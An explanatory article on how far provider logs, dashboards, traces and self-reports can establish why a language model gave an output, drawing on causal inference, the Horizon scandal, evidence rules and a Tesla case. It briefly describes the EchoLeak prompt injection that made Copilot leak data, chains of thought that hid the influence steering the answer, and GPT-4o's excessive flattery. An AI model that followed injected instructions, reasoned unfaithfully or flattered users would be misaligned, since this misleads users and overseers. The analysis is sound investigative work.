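# Can a provider's dashboards, logs and explanations show why an AI model produced a given output?

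## What is being asked when someone asks why a model produced an output?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next fragment, given the text so far, and picks one. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, coding tools and online shops' help desks. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

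The models also make things up, misstate rules and sometimes produce harmful text. When they do, customers, journalists, regulators and courts ask why. The provider (the company that trains a model, runs it for users, or both) has most of the material that could help them, including monitoring dashboards, logs and training records. Everyone else usually has only the output and perhaps a statement from the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and deploy most advanced models, though it accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information.

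Suppose a shop builds an assistant for its website on a model that another company trained. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the assistant tells her 90 days, but the shop's policy is 30 days. At least four explanations are plausible. The training data may have contained an old version of the policy, or training may have rewarded answers that please the person asking. The machines that run the model may have had a fault, or the shop's software may have given the model the wrong document along with her question.

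### How the answer came about

The model's makers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful or private material, and run a training program over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into probabilities for the next piece of text. The collected text could have included an old copy of the shop's returns page, as well as pages from many other shops that do offer 90 days. Only the provider has the full collection and the rules used to filter it.

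Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it a usable assistant. Developers therefore train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores may come from human raters or from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that human raters may score answers highly for being agreeable rather than accurate. A rater might therefore favour an answer that gives a long refund window. The provider or its contractors keep the scores, the instructions to raters and the records of the training runs.

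After that, the weights stay fixed until the next update, and they stay private unless the provider publishes them. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release, so the model that answered the customer in March may not be the one that answers an investigator in June.

The customer's message is only part of what the model received. The shop wrote a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model gets before the user's message and that the user often never sees. A harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages its memory, may also have looked up the returns policy and added it to the input. An outdated or missing policy file could have caused the error. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but sometimes hits a usage limit and gives generic advice instead. The customer's wording matters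 too, because a question like "it's 90 days, isn't it?" encourages the model to agree. She can keep a copy of her side of the conversation, but the shop or its software supplier has the system prompt and the record of what the harness fetched.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. The network takes the whole input and assigns a probability to every token. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds it to the text and repeats the process until the sampler draws a special token that ends the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, almost all the probability goes to the most likely token, while higher values spread it out. Two other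 common settings, top-k and top-p, exclude the least likely tokens. Suppose that after "refunds run for" the network gives "30" a probability of 0.8 and "90" a probability of 0.2. About one customer in five will then be told 90 days, without any malfunction in the system.

All this happens on the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the weights and return an answer, including the routing that decides which machine or model version handles a request. A wrong setting there could distort the probabilities or send the question to a different model, and only the provider (perhaps with a cloud company) would have a record of it. Many systems then pass the answer through a filter that blocks certain content. If the shop had installed a filter that checked answers against its policy, the customer might never have seen the 90 days, though a filter would not have invented that number.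 Whoever runs the filter has the record of what it let through.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks "Why did it say 90 days?" may want the facts: which words went in, which version of the model ran, which file the harness fetched and what came out. They may also want to know why this customer got this answer on this occasion, or why the assistant tends to give such answers to customers in general. People switch between these questions without noticing, and evidence that answers one well may be nearly useless for another.

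EchoLeak, a security flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the first gap. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. They reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the information needed to determine why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway, and each fault would need a different fix.

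Long before chatbots, courts had to deal with the other gap, between a general tendency and a single case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual cases. The court held that they had not shown that Lipitor can cause diabetes at the three lower doses, but left the question open for the highest. It also found that the two women whose cases had been selected for close attention could not establish that the drug had caused their diabetes.

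Dawid and Musio observe that the uncertainty in an individual case is about how two known events are related. Everyone knows that the patient took the drug and became ill, but not whether the drug made her ill. A perfect log of the refund conversation would leave an investigator in the same position. It could show the old policy in the input and "90 days" in the output, but the investigator would still not know whether the policy produced the answer.

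### A cause makes a difference

The philosopher David Lewis wrote that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) takes this as the guiding idea of a family of theories. The difference is between what happened and what would have happened without the cause. Lawyers use a version of this idea in the "but for" test when they ask, for example, whether a patient would have become ill but for a drug.

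Language models involve chance, so the test needs to be looser. Under Lewis's later definition, one event depends causally on another if it would have been much less likely without the other. The encyclopedia gives the example of a bomb that explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks, with a dial that sets how many are enough. Someone turns the dial to a low number, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause because the explosion would otherwise have been very unlikely, though still possible. Similarly, an old returns policy in the model's input may be a cause of an output because it made that output much more likely.

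Under this definition, an investigator can use a counterfactual test, which means changing the suspected cause, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) ran one on multiple-choice questions. A model answered each question 100 times as it stood and 100 times with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The study kept 40 questions on which that answer was at least 10 percentage points more common with the remark. On some of the 40, the gap may be due to chance, since with 100 runs per condition and rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. For the group as a whole, the remark clearly affected the answers, and the test showed this without examining the inside of the model.

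Whoever runs the test must decide what to put in place of the suspected cause. Dawid and Musio ask whether the patient became ill because she took 80 milligrams rather than 40, or because she took the drug for three years rather than two, which are different comparisons. In the refund case, replacing the old policy with the current one might almost eliminate the wrong answer. Deleting the old policy without replacing it might have a much smaller effect, since the model would then rely on what it learned in training. Both are fair tests of whether the document caused the answer, but they can give different results.

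An output can also have several causes at once. The stale file, the reward for pleasing answers and the customer's leading question might each have raised the chance of "90 days", and the missing filter let it through. There is no reason to expect a single root cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company wrote that changes which had each looked beneficial on their own may together have caused the problem. A provider that tests each change separately can miss this kind of fault, and so can an investigator who does the same afterwards.

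Backup causes are harder to handle. The encyclopedia describes two assassins. The first shoots the victim, and the second holds fire because he sees her shoot. If she had not fired, he would have, so the death does not depend on her shot in the simple sense, even though her shot killed the victim. Likewise, the old policy might be in both the training data and the fetched file. If an investigator deletes the file and the assistant still says 90 days, the file appears not to have caused the answer, even if it did. Lewis dealt with the assassins by following the chain of intermediate events, such as the bullet's flight. In a model, the corresponding steps are computations inside the network, which an outsider with black-box access (the ability only to send inputs and read outputs) cannot observe.

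### Why one answer is harder to explain than a habit

Suppose an investigator asks the refund question 100 times with the old policy in the input and gets "90 days" 60 times. In another 100 runs without the policy, she gets it 20 times. The policy triples the rate, so it is one cause of the assistant's tendency to answer "90 days". But because the assistant sometimes gives that answer without the policy, the customer might have received it anyway.

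One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how practitioners compare model outputs, complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". Another had asked her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times to find rare responses. A single "90 days" is just as ambiguous, because a badly broken model can produce it, but so can a working model with an unlucky random draw.

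How far do the rates get us with the single case? Dawid and Musio define the probability of causation, PC, as the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the suspected cause, given that both in fact occurred. Write RR for the risk ratio, the rate of the outcome with the cause divided by the rate without it. Then

1 − 1/RR ≤ PC ≤ P(no outcome, without the cause) / P(outcome, with the cause)

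where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. For the refund figures RR is 3, so PC lies somewhere between two thirds and 1. That would probably satisfy a civil court, which asks only whether causation is more likely than not, and any ratio above 2 clears that bar. Had the document raised the rate only from 20 to 30 in 100, the range would run from one third to 1, and the case could go either way. A ratio below 2 does not show that the document was probably harmless, although it is tempting to read it like that.

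These limits assume that the case at hand resembles the ones tested, and that the presence of the cause is unrelated to how the case would respond to it. Reruns of a model can meet these assumptions much more closely than studies of patients do, if the model version, the settings and the rest of the input match the original. More reruns will estimate the two rates more precisely, but they will not eliminate the range between the limits. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that even the best possible data on general effects cannot remove all uncertainty about a single case. The uncertainty remains because nobody can observe the same draw both with the document and without it.

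Theorists disagree about how to fill that gap. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats each draw as truly random, so the original answer carries no information about what a different input would have produced. This method requires only running the model on the changed input as often as needed, so black-box access is enough. It gives a probability of 0.8, on the refund figures, that the answer would have been something other than 90 days. Chatzi and colleagues would save the state of the random number generator at each token and replay the conversation with the same random numbers, using a sampler that keeps its original choice unless the odds have shifted against it. If the answer depended on a single token with two options, their method would give two thirds on the same figures, though neither paper discusses refunds. Both numbers fall within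 Dawid and Musio's range. They differ because the two methods hold different things fixed, and no measurement can determine which is right.

A provider that had saved the random state of the actual conversation could go further and test whether a change of input would have changed that particular answer. The result would still depend partly on the sampler, since two samplers with identical probabilities can turn the same change of input into different words. This difficulty mostly goes away only when the temperature is set to zero, so that the same input gives the same output, or nearly the same. For the assistants people use, I think claims about a tendency deserve much more confidence than claims about one answer, and an explanation that moves from the first to the second without comment leaves out a step.

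### Three kinds of material

People use three kinds of material to answer these questions, and these differ in who made them and who can test them. The first is observability data, which are the metrics, logs and traces that engineers record from a running system so they can monitor and repair it. In the refund case, a log line might show that the harness fetched a file called "returns-2021" just before the assistant answered. The line is evidence of what happened, but its value as evidence of the cause depends on how much more probable the line would be if the file caused the answer than if it did not. If the harness fetches that file before every answer, right or wrong, the line is weak evidence of the cause.

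A self-report is an explanation given by the party whose conduct is in question, whether the company or the model. The shop might publish a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, that blames an outdated document, and the assistant might give the same explanation if the customer asked. Either report could be true. But for each of their 40 questions, Macar and colleagues found a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, that ended in the professor's wrong answer but never mentioned the professor.

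Evidence is independently checkable if someone outside the provider can test it without taking the provider's word. For example, a consumer group could ask the assistant the refund question 200 times and publish the wording, dates and answers so that others could repeat the test. This would show how often the assistant gives the wrong refund period now, but not how often it did in March if the provider has updated the model since. The group also couldn't remove the old policy from the input to see how the answers changed, because the shop's harness adds it. To do that, the group would need the shop's cooperation or a copy of the whole system as it was on the day in question.

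## When does a record or a statement count as evidence of a cause?

A record, such as the log line about the fetched file, is evidence for a cause only if the record is more probable when that cause was at work than when something else was. Suppose the shop asks the provider whether a fault in the serving stack made the assistant say 90 days, and the provider sends a dashboard that looks normal for that afternoon. A normal chart would rule out a fault if every such fault turned the chart red, but it wouldn't help answer the question if such faults never show on the chart, even if every number on it is accurate.

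The likelihood ratio puts a figure on this. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. By Bayes' rule, an investigator multiplies the odds she gave an explanation beforehand by this ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 gives her no reason to change her belief, and the further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more she should change it.

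### A dashboard, a denial and a replay

In an example with invented numbers, an investigator starts with a 20% chance that a serving fault produced the answer, or odds of 1 to 4. She estimates that the dashboard would look normal with probability 0.6 if there had been a fault, because a small fault can disappear in an average, and with probability 0.95 if there had not. Seeing a normal dashboard therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, and the probability of a fault falls only slightly, to about 14%.

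The company then denies that there was a fault. She thinks it would do so with probability 0.5 if there had been one, since it might have missed the fault or preferred to keep quiet, and with probability 0.9 if there had not. The denial therefore lowers her probability of a fault from 14% to about 8%. But she can make this second update only if the denial rests on something other than the dashboard, such as an engineer's inspection of the machine. If the press office based its statement on the same chart, it would have issued the denial whether or not there was a fault. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and her probability of a fault stays at 14%.

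Now suppose someone runs the same weights on the exact input 200 times, on machines known to be sound, and never gets the wrong refund period. If the weights err 5% of the time on that input, the probability of 200 runs without an error is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 0.00004. If the weights always get this question right and a fault spoiled the answer that day, she would expect 200 clean runs. As long as these are the only two candidates, her 8% probability of a fault rises to more than 99.9%, so the replay outweighs both the dashboard and the denial.

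This result depends heavily on the assumed 5% error rate, though. If the weights produce the error only 1% of the time, 200 clean runs have a probability of about 13%, and they raise her probability from 8% to only about 40%. A shop with thousands of customers will hear about errors rarer than that. A replay must also reproduce the original conditions, which is often hard. Even so, other people can repeat the replay's count, while the 0.5 and 0.9 for the denial are guesses about a company's candour.

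### What the weight depends on

These calculations assume the dashboard is authentic, meaning it shows that system on that afternoon and nobody has altered it. If the provider could have edited the chart, the probability of seeing a normal chart given a fault rises above 0.6, and the ratio moves towards 1.

A record's completeness matters most when the evidence is something missing from it. A log with no error line shows that no error occurred only if the system would have logged one. If the system keeps records of only one request in a hundred, the customer's request will probably be missing whether or not an error occurred.

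Who selected a record can matter more than what it shows. Suppose the provider has five charts, each with the probabilities above and each independent of the others, and it publishes one that looks normal. The chance that at least one of the five looks normal is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, during a fault and almost 100% without one. An investigator who sees only the chart the provider picked should keep her estimate of the probability of a fault at about 20%. If she sees all five and all are normal, she can lower it to between 2% and 3%.

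Five charts deserve that much weight only if they are independent. Charts that draw on a single sensor share its errors, so five of them are no stronger evidence than one. If an engineer looked at the chart before writing her account of the afternoon, her account is not independent of the chart either.

Another requirement is that the record or statement could have been different. Some companies would deny a fault whether or not it happened, so their denials have a likelihood ratio of 1. An admission is far more informative, since few companies confess to faults that never happened. If the probability of an admission is 0.3 with a fault and 0.01 without one, an admission raises the investigator's estimate of the probability of a fault from 20% to about 88%.

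The provider could estimate a figure like 0.6 by counting how many of its past faults left the dashboard looking normal. An outsider usually has no list of past faults, so she cannot work out how strong the chart is as evidence, even when the provider hands it over.

### The Post Office and its computer

English courts faced the same problem with much simpler computers, and they got it badly wrong. In 1999 the Post Office, the state-owned company that ran Britain's post office network, introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran it, and it could prosecute without involving the police. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* puts the number of subpostmasters convicted between 2000 and 2015 at over 700. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled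 Post Office’s prosecution rampage* gives an average of six a year for the years just before Horizon.

A change in the law made these prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all relevant times and that any faults had not affected the output, as Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

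The Post Office had supported the change. Its lawyers called the old rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", Computer Weekly reports, and argued that courts should admit computer evidence like any other and leave the defence free to dispute its weight. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that a defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence she was unlikely to have without access to the system. The Post Office and Fujitsu had that access but no matching duty to disclose what might be unreliable. Solicitors Journal adds that the Post Office knew of bugs that subpostmasters could not see, and did not disclose them.

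The subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that computer errors had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office had blamed them. The government later overturned hundreds of convictions.

A shortfall on the screen was about as likely if the program had miscounted as if the subpostmaster had taken the money, so the likelihood ratio was close to one. Someone who thought theft twenty times as likely as a software error before seeing the shortfall should still have thought so afterwards. Courts favoured theft because of the presumption, under which they treated a software error as improbable until somebody proved one. Hundreds of shortfalls at hundreds of branches were not independent evidence of theft either, since they all came from one system. A log showing that the refund assistant wrote "90 days" has the same weakness, because stale training data, a misguided reward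 and a serving fault would all have produced the same line.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the ministry proposed to separate evidence that a device merely records from evidence that software generates, with AI in the second group. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it. In March they proposed and withdrew a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said in the March debate that he had met the minister and had the impression that she would act through the Criminal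 Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, and not through legislation. He thought this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

The case for keeping the presumption is practical. In 2024 a minister told the Lords that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). This is a serious problem if every speeding case needs a software expert. But Lord Arbuthnot read out comparisons with other countries that the current minister had sent him. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on their output. He pointed out that criminal justice has not come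 to a halt in either country. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. New court rules that allow a challenge will not help her much unless they also give her the information she needs to make one.

### Getting a record into an American court

Federal courts in the United States set a low bar for relevance. Evidence is relevant if it tends to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, so in principle any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a proposed amendment under which the judge would ask only whether a jury could reasonably find that the evidence has this tendency.

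The party offering a record must also authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate a machine's output with evidence that describes the process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying in court. An engineer at the provider could therefore certify that a log came from the server that handled the customer's question.

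Some lawyers think that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with reliability, since a genuine printout can come from an unreliable machine. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an October 2025 memo to the rules committee about this complaint. According to the memo, abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

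A record can also be hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records if the business made the record at or near the time of the event, from the information of someone with knowledge, and as a regular practice in the course of regular activity. A custodian of the records can testify that these conditions are met, or certify it in writing under Rule 902(11). The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

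An engineer's routine notes on an incident would probably qualify as a business record. A log line that no person wrote generally falls outside the hearsay rule, so any dispute is about authentication. A postmortem that a company writes after a complaint is more doubtful. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its engineer's statement about a crash as a business record, because the statement was mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains. The customer's lawyers could still use the refund postmortem against the company that wrote it, since the hearsay rule does not protect parties from their own statements. Courts have other reasons for this distinction, but it is consistent with the calculation above, in which an admission counted for much more than a denial.

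A judge can apply all these rules correctly without anyone having considered what caused the output. The certified log of the refund conversation would be authentic and relevant to whether the customer received the answer she complains about, so it could go before a jury. But it might still have a ratio of 1 as evidence that the training data, rather than the fetched file, caused the answer.

American rule-makers have also been working on rules for evidence produced by AI. They worry that someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program, for example, could present its conclusion in court without knowing how the program works. An expert who gave the same opinion would have to show that her methods were reliable. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. No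 rule squarely prevents this, although the law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules cope with most other AI evidence.

Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the standards for expert testimony to such output. It would matter if, for instance, a shop assistant asked the chatbot why it had said 90 days and the shop offered the printed reply as proof. Under the redraft Furman describes, the shop would have to notify the other side and show that the reply was based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. It would ordinarily need an expert to show this.

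The rule may never take effect. The committee published a first draft in August 2025, and most commentators thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the committee decided to study the rule further instead of sending it forward, which put any version more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at an October 2026 meeting struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

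### The data in the wrecked car

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to find the records they used, whereas somebody had already produced the records discussed so far. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S crashed in Florida, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

When a Tesla crashes, it sends the company some of its operating data, including whether Autopilot was on, as the engineer Philip Koopman explains in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Electrek (2025), in an account that is very hostile to Tesla but draws on the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes of the crash in this case, the car packed its video and other data into one file, uploaded it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Tesla nevertheless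 claimed in the lawsuit that it could not find the data.

The plaintiffs then went to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had a following for recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to the Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), he examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents and within minutes found key data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the file moments after the crash. Tesla later said in court that it had had the data on its own servers all along, according to The Spokesman-Review. It explained that it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought that the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

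In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, a verdict Tesla called wrong. Tesla had said it could not find the data. Whether it hid the file or searched badly, that statement was very weak evidence that no data existed. Companies make such statements in both good and bad faith, and an outsider can rarely tell which until the record turns up somewhere else.

The recovered file was important evidence about the last moments before the collision, but such data cannot show that a different design would have prevented it. To make that case, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict suggests that the jury accepted both points.

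The plaintiffs were also lucky that a second copy had survived in the car. A customer who talks to an online assistant has no such device to examine, because the logs are on the provider's computers. What she can get depends on what the law requires the provider to keep and disclose.

### How far to trust a provider's records

Provider records still have strengths as evidence. Software writes most logs within moments of the event, before anyone has complained. The engineers who set up this logging know the system better than any outsider, and they need accurate logs to keep it working. Forging a record convincingly would often require changing several other records of the same request. The business records rule rests on similar reasoning. An investigator who rejected all such material would usually have very little evidence left.

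This argument is mostly right about the question of what happened. If a routine log shows that the harness fetched the 2021 returns policy a second before the assistant answered, an investigator should normally believe it unless she has a specific reason for doubt. She should be more careful than a court that presumes the computer was right, because Horizon's records were also routine, the people who ran it knew it well, and it generated its figures before anyone had accused the subpostmaster.

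The argument is much weaker when the question is why the model produced an output. An assistant may confidently give the wrong refund period without any of the faults that the engineers set up their logs to catch. And although the provider made the logs before the dispute, it chooses which ones to show and writes the accompanying explanation after the dispute begins.

A provider that believes the old policy caused the answer can run the counterfactual test and publish the counts. The test is not difficult if the provider has the file, the input and the weights, so an investigator who receives only the log line should ask why nobody ran it.

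## What do dashboards and logs show, and what do they leave out?

Long before language models existed, engineers recorded what their systems did, mostly to find out why a website was slow or a payment had failed. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for such records. Its *Observability primer* describes observability as a way to ask questions about a system, including "Why is this happening?", without knowing its inner workings.

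A metric is a number that summarises many requests, such as the average response time over the past hour. A log is a timestamped record of a single event, such as a failed connection. A span records one operation, with its start time, duration and some details, and a trace is the tree of spans that belong to one request. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives the example of an assistant that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The trace shows whether the time was spent on the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts. This explains the delay because the durations of the steps roughly add up to the total, but a wrong answer can't be divided among the steps in the same way.

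### A trace of the refund question

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a record of a model call should contain. The conventions require the type of operation, the provider's name and the type of any error, as well as the conversation's identifier and the name of the requested model if the software has them. They recommend recording the temperature, the name of the model that answered, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. Recording the system prompt, the messages and the answer is optional and off by default.

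An invented trace of the customer's question might look like this:

| Span | Details without text | Text and documents, if the shop opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request (invoke_agent), 2.9 seconds | Name and version of the assistant, conversation identifier | |
| Search of the shop's files (retrieval), 0.3 seconds | Identifier of the file store | Search text "return period coat"; found returns-2021 (score 0.91) and returns-2026 (score 0.88) |
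| Call to the model (chat), 2.4 seconds | Asked for model-x, answered by model-x-0301, temperature 0.7, 1,840 tokens in, 31 out, stopped normally | System prompt, customer's message with the policy text, answer "You have 90 days" |

With the default settings, the shop would have only the middle column, which would look the same if the assistant had said 30 days. It would not have the name of the old policy file either, unless the harness wrote a separate log. The conventions specify only a document's identifier and relevance score. If the shop has since changed the text in the file returns-2021, an investigator can't determine what the model read from the identifier and needs the recorded messages.

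Text is not recorded by default because it is often sensitive and takes up a lot of space. For busy or sensitive live systems, the OpenTelemetry conventions recommend storing the text elsewhere and keeping only a reference in the trace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the format to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released it by 21 August.

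### Which causes a trace can settle

If a trace with full text shows that the model's input contained only the current policy, the old file in the shop's store did not cause this answer. If the input contained the old policy, that file may have caused it. The shop could compare past conversations with and without the old file, but questions that trigger retrieval of the 2021 policy may differ from the others in other ways, perhaps because they concern older orders. Rerunning the same question with each version of the file avoids this problem.

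A changed system prompt is also fairly easy to check as a cause. Suppose the shop told the assistant on Tuesday to be more generous, and the wrong refund periods began that day. The traces would show both wordings and the time of the change, and the shop could rerun Monday's questions with each prompt. Ezell and colleagues describe a real case from May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. Someone with both prompts and a copy of the model could test that explanation.

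The trace cannot, however, show whether training data or rewards made the weights favour "90 days", because training ends before the trace begins. Like the log line discussed earlier, the trace would be the same in either case.

Ezell and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They count a model's responses among the records that can help identify problems with the system itself, including its training data. This works for distinctive outputs. They mention that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many New York Times articles, and a model that does this was almost certainly trained on the text. But a phrase like "90 days" appears on far too many web pages to be traced to any of them.

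They also recommend that developers keep a change log for each model version, listing the data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, along with changes to the surrounding software. If wrong refund periods became common on the day of an update, and the shop had changed nothing, the investigator could find possible causes in the change log. But one update often contains several changes, and the log would not show which of them was responsible.

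### What an average hides

Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a fault on a few machines doubles the rate to 10% in the 1% of traffic they handle. The overall error rate is then

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 10% = 5.05%

A rise from 5.00% to 5.05% would be hard to notice on a chart. Even if the faulty machines got every answer wrong, the overall error rate would only reach 5.95%.

Chance variation makes the fault even harder to see. If someone checks 10,000 answers a day, the standard error of the daily rate is about 0.22 percentage points, more than four times the rise. The rise would reach two standard errors only after about 760,000 checked answers, and by then a change in what customers ask could easily have changed the rate more than the fault did. If the engineers check only answers from the faulty machines, they need just 76 to reach the same two-standard-error threshold.

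To do this they need to know which machine handled each request. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the fields for AI records, has no field for routing, hardware or batch size. A trace can include a server address, but in a shop's trace this will usually be the provider's public address. Only the provider can divide the traffic by machine, and only if its own systems record the routing. Anthropic has published an account of several serving faults that affected only some requests. Among 100 groups of machines, a few sound ones will look as bad as a faulty one by chance, so engineers should check any suspicious group again on new answers.

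A dashboard shows only what somebody chose to measure. The standard metrics in *Inside the LLM Call* are call duration and token count, which help engineers control costs and find delays. A confident answer of "90 days" is quick and cheap to produce and returns no error code, so these metrics would not reveal a mistake in it.

Someone has to grade the answers before a dashboard can chart an error rate. OpenTelemetry has fields for the test's name (such as relevance), a score, a label (such as "pass") and an explanation. The grader is often another language model, a setup Ezell and colleagues also describe. A model that grades relevance would probably give "90 days" a high score, since the answer addresses the question. A model that grades correctness needs the policy, and if the harness gives it the 2021 file, it will pass the wrong answer.

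Even a reasonably good grader distorts the charted error rate. Suppose it catches 60% of wrong answers and mistakenly fails 3% of right ones. If the true error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the charted rate rises by only about half, from 5.85% to 8.7%. The charted rate may also change when the provider switches to a new grading model, even if the assistant has not changed.

A November 2026 post on OpenTelemetry's blog warns that an empty chart can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

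### What is usually missing from the logs

A trace can show a more precise name for the model that answered, such as gpt-4-0613 when the shop had asked for gpt-4. But the provider supplies that name, and could change the serving software or even the weights without changing it. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field also reflects only the recording software's best knowledge and may differ from the actual provider, because some companies offer other companies' models through the same interface.

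Instructions may also be missing. The shop can record its own system prompt, but its trace cannot include anything the provider adds after the request arrives. Recording software may also shorten, filter or edit messages before saving them, as a shop might do to remove card numbers. The recorded input may therefore differ from what the model received, even if nobody falsified the transcript. An ordinary log also doesn't show whether it was edited later, a problem that tamper-evident logs address.

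The random seed, a number that sets the starting point of the sampler's random draws, appears in a trace only if the request included one. According to the conventions, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. The traces have no standard field for the numerical details of the computation, such as how many requests the machine was processing at once.

Providers also delete records. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Under a 30-day rule, the refund customer could easily discover the error too late. If she believes she has 90 days to return the coat and brings it back on day 60, she learns that the answer was wrong a month after the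 provider deleted its copy.

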